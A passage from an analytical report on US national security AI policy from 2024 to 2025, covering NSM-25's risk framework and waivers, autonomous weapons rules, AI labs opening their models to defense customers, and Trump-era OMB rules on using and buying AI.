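The first requirement was a risk and impact assessment. For a language model that helps decide who belongs on a watchlist, the agency would have to state the purpose, the expected benefits and the ways the model might fail, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency could not use the model. It also had to consider whether the data came from a reliable source and covered the range of cases that would arise in practice.

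The agency then had to test the model in realistic conditions. A reviewer not directly involved in developing the model was to evaluate it separately "to the extent practicable". The agency also had to check for unlawful discrimination and harmful bias, including whether the model was less accurate for some demographic groups.

The agency also had to train analysts in the model's limits and likely errors and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily. It had to make clear who was accountable for decisions and give staff a way to report unsafe or prohibited uses. Once the model was in service, the agency had to keep monitoring and testing it, with periodic human reviews.

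Agencies also had to notify federal employees, service members and people with job offers when AI had informed a decision against them about hiring, promotion, pay or health. Where practicable, agencies had to let them appeal to a human.

Patel said the practices for high-impact AI broadly resembled OMB's and welcomed the added requirement to assess data quality. But many of the practices depended on words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient", so two agencies could follow the same rule with very different amounts of care.

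### Chief AI officers and waivers

Each agency had 60 days, until December 23, 2024, to appoint a chief AI officer and set up a board of senior officials to govern its use of AI, if it did not already have them. It also had to compile a yearly inventory of its high-impact uses, describing the purpose, benefits and risks of each and how it was managing those risks. It had to send the inventory to the president's national security adviser but did not have to publish it.

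The chief AI officer could waive one or more of the minimum practices for a specific system, for up to a year at a time, with the option to renew. The officer first had to consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officials or other relevant staff. The officer then had to find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that following the practice would do one of the following:

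- increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety;
- create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations";
- cause exceptionally grave damage to national security.

The ground concerning agency operations was probably the easiest to meet, because an agency with an urgent mission might consider months of testing an unacceptable impediment.

Chief AI officers could not delegate the power to grant waivers, and they had to review every waiver annually and reassess it if conditions changed significantly. They had to tell the agency's leaders about each waiver immediately, and the department head and the national security adviser within three days, but they did not need approval from any of them. Departments also had to publish the total number of waivers each year and how many were active.

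Allen and Goldston observed that the waiver process greatly increased the authority of chief AI officers. It also gave them conflicting duties. The officers who were supposed to remove barriers to AI and promote its benefits also oversaw compliance, granted waivers, and could serve as the independent evaluators of a system.

### Autonomous weapons

The Framework left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The version in force in 2024, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), had replaced a 2012 directive and defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

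The directive banned neither type. It required weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the Pentagon did not define. A commander's decision to launch a weapon might count as appropriate judgment even if nobody approved the individual targets. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticized the directive for keeping this ambiguity from the 2012 version.

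Autonomous weapons generally needed approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fielded them. The officials had to confirm, among other things, that realistic testing was planned and that lawyers had reviewed the weapon. Some systems were exempt, such as operator-supervised defenses of bases and ships against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense could also waive the reviews when the military need was urgent. Experts told the trade publication Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision clarified this process without adding major new limits on development.

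The directive did not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. A general-purpose model that searches intelligence reports and suggests targets to a human planner would therefore usually come under the Framework instead.

*New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, noted that the directive applied only to the Defense Department and so left out the CIA, which uses armed drones. An official on the press call said the Framework required adherence to the directive. That requirement might have extended the directive's policies to other agencies, but the Framework's wording is unclear on this point.

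A reporter on the call asked whether the United States might join a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which the UN hoped to see by 2026. The officials did not answer directly but pointed to the directive, the Framework and a 2023 political declaration on military AI that about 60 countries had joined. The declaration is not legally binding, but the Framework told agencies to follow its principles. Trump started the process of updating the directive in June 2026, according to Mondaq.

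### Self-policing and secrecy

Civil liberties groups had sought strong safeguards in July 2024, when more than a dozen organizations, including the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), sent an open letter to Sullivan and other officials, SpaceDaily reported. When the documents came out, the ACLU objected that agencies would be able to "police themselves", according to ABC News' *New rules for US national security agencies balance AI's promise*. Miller's *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups* (2024) reported that CDT also thought the administration relied too much on self-policing. EPIC's *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024) found no clear requirement for independent oversight.

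Two former members of the National Security Council staff raised similar concerns in Just Security. Brianna Rosen compared the waiver process to agencies grading their own homework. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, noted that NSM-25 did not require reports to Congress. She also thought officials from several agencies should generally review high-impact operations together.

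The text largely supports these critics. Each agency decided for itself whether a use was high-impact, assessed the risks and granted its own waivers. Toomey pointed out that neither document mentioned the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent watchdog that reviews counterterrorism programs. However, the Framework provided one indirect route to outside scrutiny by requiring civil liberties officers to describe every waiver in the reports they must send to Congress and the Board under section 803 of a 2007 law.

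It was unclear how much those reports would reveal. Patel said earlier ones had often been sanitized and short on detail, and that agencies might interpret the protection of intelligence sources broadly. She also doubted that internal offices could provide an effective check. She said the two at the Department of Homeland Security had consistently failed to stop abuses such as racial profiling and intelligence reports on journalists. The Brennan Center also cited a February 2024 GAO finding that the department's AI inventory was incomplete.

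The public would learn how many waivers existed but might not learn what they were for. Patel added that outsiders often could not tell whether a program came under the Framework or OMB's rules, which made it hard to know which safeguards to expect. In *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a commentary organized by DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, experts were more positive about transparency and praised the requirement for unclassified reports. They also repeated the complaint about narrow prohibitions, but this was only partly an independent judgment because Toomey and Patel were among the contributors.

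Toomey also criticized the lack of notice and redress for people harmed by AI. The Framework suggested that oversight officials ensure there were procedures for handling complaints, but only federal personnel had to be told when AI contributed to a decision against them. A traveler whom AI had wrongly flagged as a threat might never know they had grounds to complain.

### Whether clear rules speed adoption

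The administration defended the limits mainly with Sullivan's argument that they would speed adoption, because "uncertainty breeds caution". This argument works best for ordinary uses. An official who wanted a model to translate documents or write software could check the two lists, see that neither covered the project, and proceed with more confidence. The Framework encouraged but did not require agencies to apply the minimum practices to such uses.

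For high-impact uses, the limits could easily slow adoption instead. The agency had to complete an assessment, test the system and train its operators, all of which take time. The definition of high-impact use was also broad enough to create new doubts, since officials had to judge whether a use might create significant risks to "democratic values" or "international norms". The precautions might still save time later if they prevented a failure that would have made an agency abandon a system.

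Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried that the limits might unduly restrict useful applications while rivals such as China ignored them. Sullivan's argument reasonably addresses Pugh's concern, but not the ACLU's. Officials can learn from clear rules what is allowed, but people outside the agency still cannot see whether officials are following them. An independent reviewer could have checked compliance without making the rules less clear.

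## January 2024 to February 2025: labs open their models to defense customers

NSM-25 and the Framework directed agencies but left each lab free to choose its customers. At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Meta still banned military use of their models, and Anthropic had not announced any exceptions for intelligence agencies to its usage policy. Google had pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons. By February 2025, all four companies had relaxed their limits.

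The table lists their steps in order. Only OpenAI's statement of October 24, 2024, credited a federal directive.

| Date | Step | Directive mentioned | Other events around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 10, 2024 | OpenAI removes its ban on "military and warfare" uses | None | OpenAI is helping with a Pentagon cybersecurity contest |
| June 2024 | Anthropic lets selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis | None | White House staff are drafting NSM-25 |
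| August 8, 2024 | Microsoft and Palantir agree to offer GPT-4 on classified networks | None | Google DeepMind employees protest military work that summer |
| October 17, 2024 (reported) | OpenAI seeks Pentagon work through the reseller Carahsoft | None reported | OpenAI hires Palantir's security chief |
| October 24, 2024 | OpenAI explains its approach to national security | NSM-25 | *Biden issues NSM-25* |
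| November 4, 2024 | Meta opens Llama to defense agencies and contractors | None | Reuters reports that Chinese military-linked researchers used Llama |
| November 7, 2024 | Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon offer Claude on a classified network | None | Trump wins the election on November 5 |
| December 4, 2024 | OpenAI and Anduril agree to work on defenses against drones | None | The Pentagon launches its AI Rapid Capabilities Cell on December 11 |
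| February 4, 2025 | Google removes its pledge on weapons and surveillance | None | Trump takes office on January 20 |

### OpenAI drops its military ban

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare." The company then rewrote the policy without announcing the change, which The Intercept revealed in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). The new policy still prohibited harming people and developing or using weapons, but it no longer mentioned the military.

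OpenAI said at first that it wanted the policy to be clearer and easier to read. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, would not tell The Intercept whether the rule against harm covered all military use. Felix later gave a more specific reason, saying the company wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools developed with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

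On January 16, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said many people had thought the old "blanket prohibition on military" use ruled out work that OpenAI considered beneficial. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024), the company was already helping with DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build software that automatically finds and fixes security flaws. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were helping too. OpenAI had also held early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans.

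OpenAI told The Washington Times (2024) that its old policy had been unclear about whether such projects were allowed. The new wording therefore allowed military work that had already begun. In its quoted explanations, OpenAI did not mention Executive Order 14110, which Biden had signed ten weeks before the change.

The Pentagon may also have used OpenAI's models while the ban was in force. In 2026, Gizmodo cited a Wired report that the department had experimented with them in 2023 through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Wired relied on unnamed sources for the experiments, but Microsoft confirmed that it had made the service available to the government that year under Microsoft's own terms. If the report is correct, OpenAI's ban did little to restrict military use of its models through Microsoft.

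The Pentagon had identified more than 180 possible uses for generative AI, The Washington Times reported, but Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had said in November 2023 that most commercial systems were not mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles.

Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, objected that OpenAI's new policy put compliance with the law ahead of safety, when much military activity is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who studies military technology, thought the change might let OpenAI support military operations as long as it avoided weapons development "narrowly defined". This question arose in practice that December, when OpenAI reached an agreement with Anduril.

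### Claude and GPT-4 for intelligence agencies

In June 2024, Anthropic kept its general usage policy but wrote contract exceptions that let "carefully selected government agencies" use its model, Claude, for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomacy to prevent it.

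Anthropic kept its restrictions on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. An analyst at an approved agency could ask Claude to look for signs of a troop buildup in foreign reports, but not to help design a weapon. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, the second level on Anthropic's risk scale. The company would have to decide separately whether to extend them to a more dangerous model.

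Anthropic also made Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet available through Amazon's government cloud and its marketplace for U.S. intelligence agencies. In the announcement, it said it was adapting its agreements to the "unique needs, missions, and legal authorities of governments" and cited its safety work with governments, including giving Britain's AI Safety Institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. It did not mention the 2023 executive order or the national security memorandum then in preparation.

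On August 8, 2024, Microsoft and Palantir announced a plan to offer GPT-4 and other OpenAI models on Microsoft's clouds for secret and top secret data. They would combine Palantir's software with Azure OpenAI, the Microsoft service that sells access to the models. Palantir said agencies could use the combination for logistics, contracting and action planning, among other tasks.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, called the arrangement "a step change" in the company's support for defense and intelligence agencies. Neither company cited a federal directive. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Palantir Aim to Sell AI to US Defense, Spy Agencies* (2024) treated the agreement as a sales effort, which seems fair, since the companies did not announce a government contract. Agencies still had to accredit the services before anyone could use them.

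OpenAI did not take part in the announcement, although its model was a main part of the product. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and an established defense supplier.

### OpenAI before and on October 24

By October 2024, OpenAI was also trying to sell to the Pentagon through Carahsoft, a contractor that resells technology companies' software to the government. Lazzaro described the partnership in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* on October 17, a week before NSM-25, citing a Forbes report. The same week, OpenAI hired Palantir's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, as its own.

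ChainCatcher's *OpenAI partners with government contractors to enter the defense contracting market* summarized the Forbes report. OpenAI had gained a place on CHESS, a defense purchasing tool that lets agencies buy services quickly, with little paperwork, but it had not yet signed a Pentagon contract through it. Over the previous year, Carahsoft had sold $108,000 worth of ChatGPT licenses to NASA and just over $70,000 worth of OpenAI licenses to the National Gallery of Art, small sums for a company of OpenAI's size. Neither Lazzaro nor ChainCatcher quoted OpenAI on why it wanted defense work or mentioned a directive as the reason.

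Other companies were already selling generative AI to the Pentagon. Lazzaro reported that the department had 83 active generative AI contracts, each worth between $4 million and $60 million. OpenAI was not on the list of contractors, although it might have been working under another firm's contract.

On October 24, OpenAI published a statement calling NSM-25 "an important step forward" in efforts to advance AI in line with democratic values (OpenAI, 2024). The company praised the memorandum's combination of government use and guardrails, and agreed that the country needed more chips, electricity and data centers.

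The company came closest to linking its plans to the directive when it wrote that the White House's new framework "opens up the potential to support more national security work". The possible examples it gave were scientific research, logistics, translation, summarizing documents, and studying and reducing harm to civilians. It did not announce a new contract, a new product, or a change to its usage policy.

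OpenAI also said it had spent "the past several months" developing a framework for reviewing national security partnerships. Its product policy and national security teams would judge each proposed use against its usage policy and four values: democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. The values were broad, and OpenAI did not explain in the statement how it would resolve conflicts between them. A proposal to help protect soldiers, for example, might make them safer but also contribute to an operation that harmed other people.

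The statement described OpenAI's existing work with DARPA on cyber defense and with Los Alamos National Laboratory on bioscience, as well as the U.S. Agency for International Development's use of ChatGPT to reduce paperwork. The company repeated that its policies prohibited using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. In January it had also listed communications surveillance as a prohibited use. The October statement did not mention surveillance, but it was a summary of the policy, so the omission does not show that OpenAI had dropped the rule.

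### Meta opens Llama

Meta let people download its Llama models for free, so a military contractor could easily get a copy, but Meta's acceptable use policy prohibited military use. On November 4, 2024, the day before the presidential election, Meta gave U.S. agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama for defense and national security, but kept the ban for other military users. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) reported the approval and noted the policy's restrictions.

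Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. He named 14 companies that would help bring Llama to the government, including Amazon, Microsoft, Palantir, Anduril and Lockheed Martin. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster, and Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyze data. Scale AI, which prepares data and models for AI customers, was adapting it for more sensitive tasks, such as planning operations and finding adversaries' vulnerabilities.

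Clegg wrote that Meta wanted "to play its part to support the safety, security and economic prosperity of America". He also argued that a global standard for open-source AI would probably emerge, and that it would be better for it to be based on American models than Chinese ones. This gave Meta a reason to want agencies to adopt Llama even though the model was free.

The announcement came 11 days after NSM-25, but Clegg did not mention the memorandum. He cited the 2023 political declaration on military AI, which does not order agencies to adopt AI.

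A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used Llama without Meta's permission. They had adapted a year-old version to build ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta replied that the alleged role of a single, outdated model was "irrelevant" given the scale of China's own investment in AI. Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited the report as evidence that the United States needed tighter export controls.

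Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, doubted that Meta had acted because of the Reuters story, since it could hardly have assembled so many partnerships in a couple of days. Meyer still thought Meta was partly responding to the wider worry behind the reaction in Congress, because lawmakers might restrict its ability to release models freely if they decided that doing so helped China. Meyer also questioned how much ChatBIT mattered, because its Llama version was far from the best available and it was unclear whether anyone was using the tool.

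### Anthropic and OpenAI work with defense contractors

On November 7, two days after the election, Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to offer Claude to defense and intelligence agencies. Palantir had made the Claude 3 and 3.5 models available in its AI software earlier that month. It ran them in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6, so agencies could use Claude on data classified up to secret.

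The companies expected Claude to process large amounts of data, find patterns and help officials make urgent decisions, while those officials kept the authority to decide. Kate Earle Jensen, Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships, said the company was proud to bring "responsible AI solutions to U.S. classified environments". Jensen expected Claude to improve intelligence analysis and reduce the time spent on routine tasks. The companies did not mention NSM-25, which had been issued two weeks earlier.

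Their evidence for these benefits came from a private business. Sankar said an American insurer had used Palantir's software and Claude to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. But an insurance application differs from an intelligence report, in which sources may be unreliable or trying to deceive the reader.

The partnership also explicitly included defense agencies, which were not among the customers Anthropic had discussed in June. The companies did not say how the June exceptions would apply to these agencies. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) observed that companies with government contracting experience had an advantage as Washington hurried to adopt AI.

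Later in November, *The new 'land grab' for AI companies* (Hays, 2024) reported that military and intelligence offices were testing models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French lab Mistral. Most of the projects were small, and agencies often wanted help with office work, such as sorting data or using a chatbot with extra security. One AI executive admitted that most AI products were "not that useful yet" to the military or anyone else.

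Hays described several reasons besides government policy for the labs' interest in defense work. The labs were under pressure to earn a return on the huge cost of developing and running AI, and defense contracts could bring in money for years. Investors had become more comfortable with military work, and layoffs across the technology industry had made employees less likely to protest. Trump's election also seemed likely to help companies that wanted Pentagon business.

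In a separate count, Fortune found that the Pentagon had paid nearly $1 billion to AI companies over two years. The recipients included specialist firms such as Morsecorp, which works on autonomous vehicles, so the total is a poor measure of how much the frontier labs had earned. OpenAI still prohibited the development of weapons, so Hays overstated the change in its usage policy by writing that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had removed any commitment to limits on defense work.

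On December 4, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes weapons and military software. The companies planned to improve systems that protect U.S. and allied forces from drones and other aircraft. They would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats and use the models to help operators make sense of information quickly. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called the partnership OpenAI's most significant move into defense so far.

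In their joint announcement, Anduril and OpenAI gave competition with China as a main reason for their partnership (Anduril, 2024). They warned that the United States could lose its technological advantage, and said they wanted the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to have the most advanced and safe AI available. NSM-25 had a similar aim, but the companies did not cite it. Altman said the partnership would help ensure that OpenAI's technology "protects U.S. military personnel".

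The work was defensive and, as described, aimed at drones and other aerial devices. But the companies wanted the system to help "detect, assess and respond" to threats, and a response might include shooting something down. OpenAI's policy still banned using its technology to develop weapons or destroy property. The announcement promised oversight and accountability protocols but did not explain how the project would comply with those bans. The partnership showed that, as Suchman had expected, the January change left room for military work close to the use of weapons.

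Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) described the partnership as one of a growing number between AI companies and the defense industry. In January 2025, OpenAI also announced ChatGPT Gov, a version of its chatbot for government agencies, according to R&D World.

### Google withdraws its pledge

Google had the longest public dispute over military AI. In 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter opposing its work on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used Google's software to analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) recounts this history and shows that on January 30, 2025, the principles still listed four applications Google would not pursue.

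The list covered weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, technology likely to cause overall harm, and uses that went against international law and human rights. But as Hays noted, Google had explicitly kept the right to work with the armed forces, and the weapons pledge applied to technology whose main purpose was to injure people or directly help others do so. Google could sell the Pentagon ordinary cloud computing without breaking that pledge.

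On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the new principles in a post mainly about the company's annual report on responsible AI. They wrote in Google's *Responsible AI* that AI had become widely used and that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They wanted companies and democratic governments to work together on AI that, among other aims, "supports national security".

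The new principles replaced the specific prohibitions with more general conditions. Google would consider whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks, stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and use human oversight. It would also consider whether a customer wanted specially developed technology or a widely available general-purpose product. Google might still reject a weapons project under these conditions, but it no longer promised to do so.

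Hassabis and Manyika did not cite NSM-25 or any order from Trump. They mentioned a NIST risk management framework and standards from the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization, none of which directed defense agencies to buy AI. They mentioned these only to show that common guidance on responsible AI now existed.

Daily Sabah's *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* pointed out that Google made the change two weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Trump's inauguration. When a reporter asked about the missing promises, a spokesperson referred to the company's post, which did not mention them. Google also declined to answer specific questions from Tiku and De Vynck about its policies on weapons and surveillance, so customers and employees could not tell which projects it would now accept.

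## January to July 2025: Trump's orders, OMB guidance and the AI Action Plan

Trump began to take apart Biden's AI policy two weeks before Google withdrew its pledge. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, he revoked Executive Order 14110. The revocation is one of many cancellations of Biden directives listed in Executive Order 14148, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an annotated copy of the federal law on AI.

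This ended the order but left open what would happen to the actions agencies had taken under it, as the Washington think tank Brookings explained in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. OMB had issued two memoranda on how agencies should use and buy AI, and Biden had issued NSM-25.

### Executive Order 14179

Trump addressed those documents three days later in Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it U.S. policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump also wrote that AI systems must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", an idea he turned into a rule for vendors that July.

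The order gave White House staff 180 days, until July 22, 2025, to submit an action plan for carrying out the policy. The president's science adviser, his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser were to lead the work. OMB had 60 days, until March 24, to revise its two memoranda as necessary. It issued the new versions on April 3, ten days late. The White House published the action plan on July 23.

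The same three advisers also had to "immediately" review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110 and identify anything that conflicted with the new policy or stood in its way. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. If that took time, they had to grant "all available exemptions" in the meantime. The order set no end date for the review and did not require anyone to publish the findings.

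Trump justified the order by describing some existing AI policies as barriers to innovation, but he gave no examples. The description fits NSM-25 poorly, since Biden wanted it to speed up adoption, though it fits the precautions in the 2024 Framework somewhat better.

### What the review did to NSM-25

The review almost certainly covered NSM-25, since Biden had issued it to fulfill section 4.8 of the revoked order and Trump's order covered all policies and directives "taken pursuant to" that order. The White House does not appear to have published any finding about NSM-25, which stayed in force, unchanged, until June 2026.

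The way Trump set up the review may partly explain this. He told agency heads to rescind agency actions, but they could not rescind NSM-25 because it was a presidential memorandum. The reviewers could only recommend that Trump rescind it. He also named the two OMB memoranda he wanted revised and did not name NSM-25. Biden's order on AI infrastructure, signed six days before he left office, also outlasted January, remaining in force until July 23, 2025, as Counsel Stack notes.

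Trump's order could still have changed how agencies carried out the memorandum, because an agency head could suspend internal rules written to comply with it. The order's clause on exemptions might also have mattered, because the Framework let chief AI officers waive its precautions for high-impact AI. An officer who thought those precautions hindered American dominance could have read the order as a reason to grant more waivers. There is no public evidence that any officer did so, but departments had to publish only the number of waivers.

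Many of NSM-25's deadlines fell in the first months of Trump's term. Because of the review, staff drafting new rules or procurement recommendations could not know whether the memorandum would survive, which gave them a reason to wait. Projects that suited both presidents continued, such as the TRAINS task force and the Pentagon's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell.

Later White House documents suggest that Trump's staff did not base their own policy on NSM-25. A footnote in OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, had referred agencies to the national security memorandum to be written under section 4.8. Vought's April 2025 memorandum dropped this reference, and the AI Action Plan's recommendations do not mention NSM-25. NSM-25 and the Framework's prohibitions still bound defense and intelligence agencies, but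 the White House made no visible effort to enforce them.

### New rules for using AI

Biden's budget director, Shalanda Young, had issued M-24-10, the main rules for agencies' use of AI outside national security systems, in March 2024. Vought replaced it with M-25-21 on April 3, 2025. M-25-21 kept most of the structure but dropped several protections for individuals.

| Subject | M-24-10 (Biden) | M-25-21 (Trump) |
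|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers | Required | Kept |
| Yearly inventories of AI uses | Required, except for the Pentagon and intelligence agencies | Kept, with the same exceptions |
| AI that needs safeguards | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | A single "high-impact" category |
| Testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring and training | Due by December 1, 2024 | Kept, but due by April 3, 2026 |
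| Waivers | Allowed if a safeguard would increase risk or seriously impede critical operations | Kept on the same grounds |
| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if limited in scale and duration |
| Notice to people when AI leads to a decision against them | Required for rights-impacting AI | Dropped |
| Choice of a human instead of AI | Required where practicable for rights-impacting AI | Dropped, except for some pilots |
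| Appeal to a human | Required where practicable for rights-impacting AI | Kept "when appropriate" |
| Unequal results for different groups | Agencies had to look for disparities and reduce harmful ones | Agencies assess effects on civil rights and plan how to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination |

Vought's new deadline gave agencies another year to put the safeguards in place. Under Biden's rules, they should already have had them in place for four months, or stopped using the AI, unless they had an extension or a waiver. An agency that had missed the first deadline could now keep using a noncompliant system until April 2026 without breaking OMB's AI rules.

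Vought also made it easier for agencies to decide that a use did not need safeguards. Both memoranda listed uses that agencies had to presume were risky, such as identifying criminal suspects or assessing immigrants. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could find that a listed use was not risky. The officer had to base the finding on a documented risk assessment and report it to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, another official could make the finding and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB would see the finding only on request. Agencies still had to publish a summary of each finding.

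M-25-21's exemption for pilots is useful because an agency often cannot tell how well a model works until staff try it. An office could test a model that sorts benefit claims before completing a full impact assessment. The chief AI officer had to certify the pilot, and the agency had to let the people affected choose whether to take part when possible. But the memo does not define the "limited scale and duration" required of a pilot, so a pilot could affect many people before the safeguards applied.

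Dropping the duty to notify people also weakened the right to appeal. A person denied a benefit can contest the decision, but may not know that a model contributed to it, and so may not know to challenge the model's output. The 2024 Framework left travelers and other members of the public in a similar position.

Officials defended the changes as a way to reduce delays. In the announcement from the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The AI Action Plan later credited OMB with "reducing onerous rules" from the Biden years.

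Outside observers saw less of a break. Brookings emphasized continuity in its title, and the trade publication MeriTalk described the new memoranda as "largely pursuing the same goals". National Law Review focused more on the differences, including the push for faster adoption and the strong preference for American AI. The continuity is clearer for agency managers, who kept the same officers, inventories and most of the same tests, than for people subject to agency decisions, who lost notice and the option of a human alternative.

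The two memoranda applied to defense and intelligence agencies to almost the same extent. Neither covered AI in national security systems. For other systems, the Pentagon had to follow the minimum safeguards, but intelligence agencies did not. A Pentagon tool that ranked civilian employees for promotion could therefore be high-impact AI under M-25-21.

M-25-21 did not repeat OMB's 2024 requirement that agencies publish yearly totals for AI uses they did not list individually, including the Pentagon's. Agencies had to report how many of these uses affected rights or safety and whether those uses complied with the safeguards. The totals had been one of the few ways for the public to learn how much AI the Pentagon used for ordinary business.

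Vought's list of presumed high-impact uses also includes attacks and active defense that could seriously injure people. That entry probably applies to few military uses, because weapons systems are generally national security systems, which are exempt.

### New rules for buying AI

Biden's OMB had released M-24-18, its memorandum on buying AI, on October 3, 2024, three weeks before NSM-25. The White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024) presented the memorandum as a way to manage risks while promoting a competitive market. On April 3, 2025, Vought replaced it with M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025).

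Both memoranda aimed to prevent vendor lock-in, which occurs when changing suppliers costs so much that an agency stays with a worse or more expensive product. With a language model, this can happen gradually as an agency stores its documents in the vendor's format, builds software around the vendor's interface and trains staff on the product. When a better model appears, switching means redoing much of that work.

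M-25-22 required contracts to include protections against vendor lock-in. Contracts could, for example, require the vendor to pass on its knowledge to agency staff, make data and models portable, give the agency rights to code and models produced under the contract, or be open about licensing and prices. Agencies could also favor vendors that charged uniform public prices and did not use minimum spending requirements or exclusive discounts to keep customers.

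Much of this repeats M-24-18, in places almost word for word. The earlier memorandum, reproduced in AGORA's *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government* (2024), was more specific on some points. For example, it asked vendors not to charge agencies for moving their data elsewhere, and it generally opposed contract terms that stopped agencies from telling each other what they paid. (AGORA is an online collection of AI laws and policies.)

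M-25-22 also required contracts to permanently bar vendors from training public or commercial models on an agency's nonpublic data without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies had to test proposed products as far as practicable, and any independent evaluation had to use test data that the vendor could not see. A vendor that has seen the test data can tune its model to do better on the test than it would in actual use.

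Several of Biden's other requirements disappeared:

- Vendors of AI that affected rights or safety were to report serious incidents within 72 hours, or within a time suited to their severity.
- Vendors of general-purpose generative AI had to make realistic synthetic images, audio and video identifiable as AI-generated.
- Those vendors also had to document their safety tests, including attempts to make the model misbehave.
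- Agencies were to consider the energy and water that such models used.

OMB promised separate "playbooks" on generative AI and other technologies, so some of this advice could return in another form. Under M-24-18, an agency could accept the AI Safety Institute's documents as part of the required evidence about a model's safety. M-25-22 has no such provision, which removed a possible commercial reason for labs to work with the institute. A lab could still volunteer for the institute's tests, but they would no longer help it satisfy OMB's contract terms.

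The loss was limited in practice because most of Biden's buying rules had hardly taken effect. Young signed M-24-18 on September 24, 2024, but for most contracts it applied only to solicitations issued on or after March 23, 2025, 180 days later and eleven days before Vought rescinded the memorandum. M-25-22 had its own 180-day delay, until September 30, 2025. Solicitations that agencies issued between the rescission and that date generally fell under neither set of contract terms, even as the government was starting to buy more from the labs.

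Vought also told agencies to buy American by maximizing their use of AI "developed and produced in the United States". This favored OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI over foreign labs such as Mistral. OMB did not explain how much of a model's development had to take place in the United States, a difficult question when the engineers, data and chips may come from several countries.

Like M-24-18, M-25-22 exempted intelligence agencies and any AI bought as part of a national security system. Its rules on lock-in applied if the Army bought a chatbot to draft routine personnel letters, but not if the NSA bought the same chatbot for the same purpose. The rules also did not cover a model that the Army bought to plan operations on a classified network, where accreditation can make changing suppliers especially slow.

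### What kind of document the AI Action Plan was

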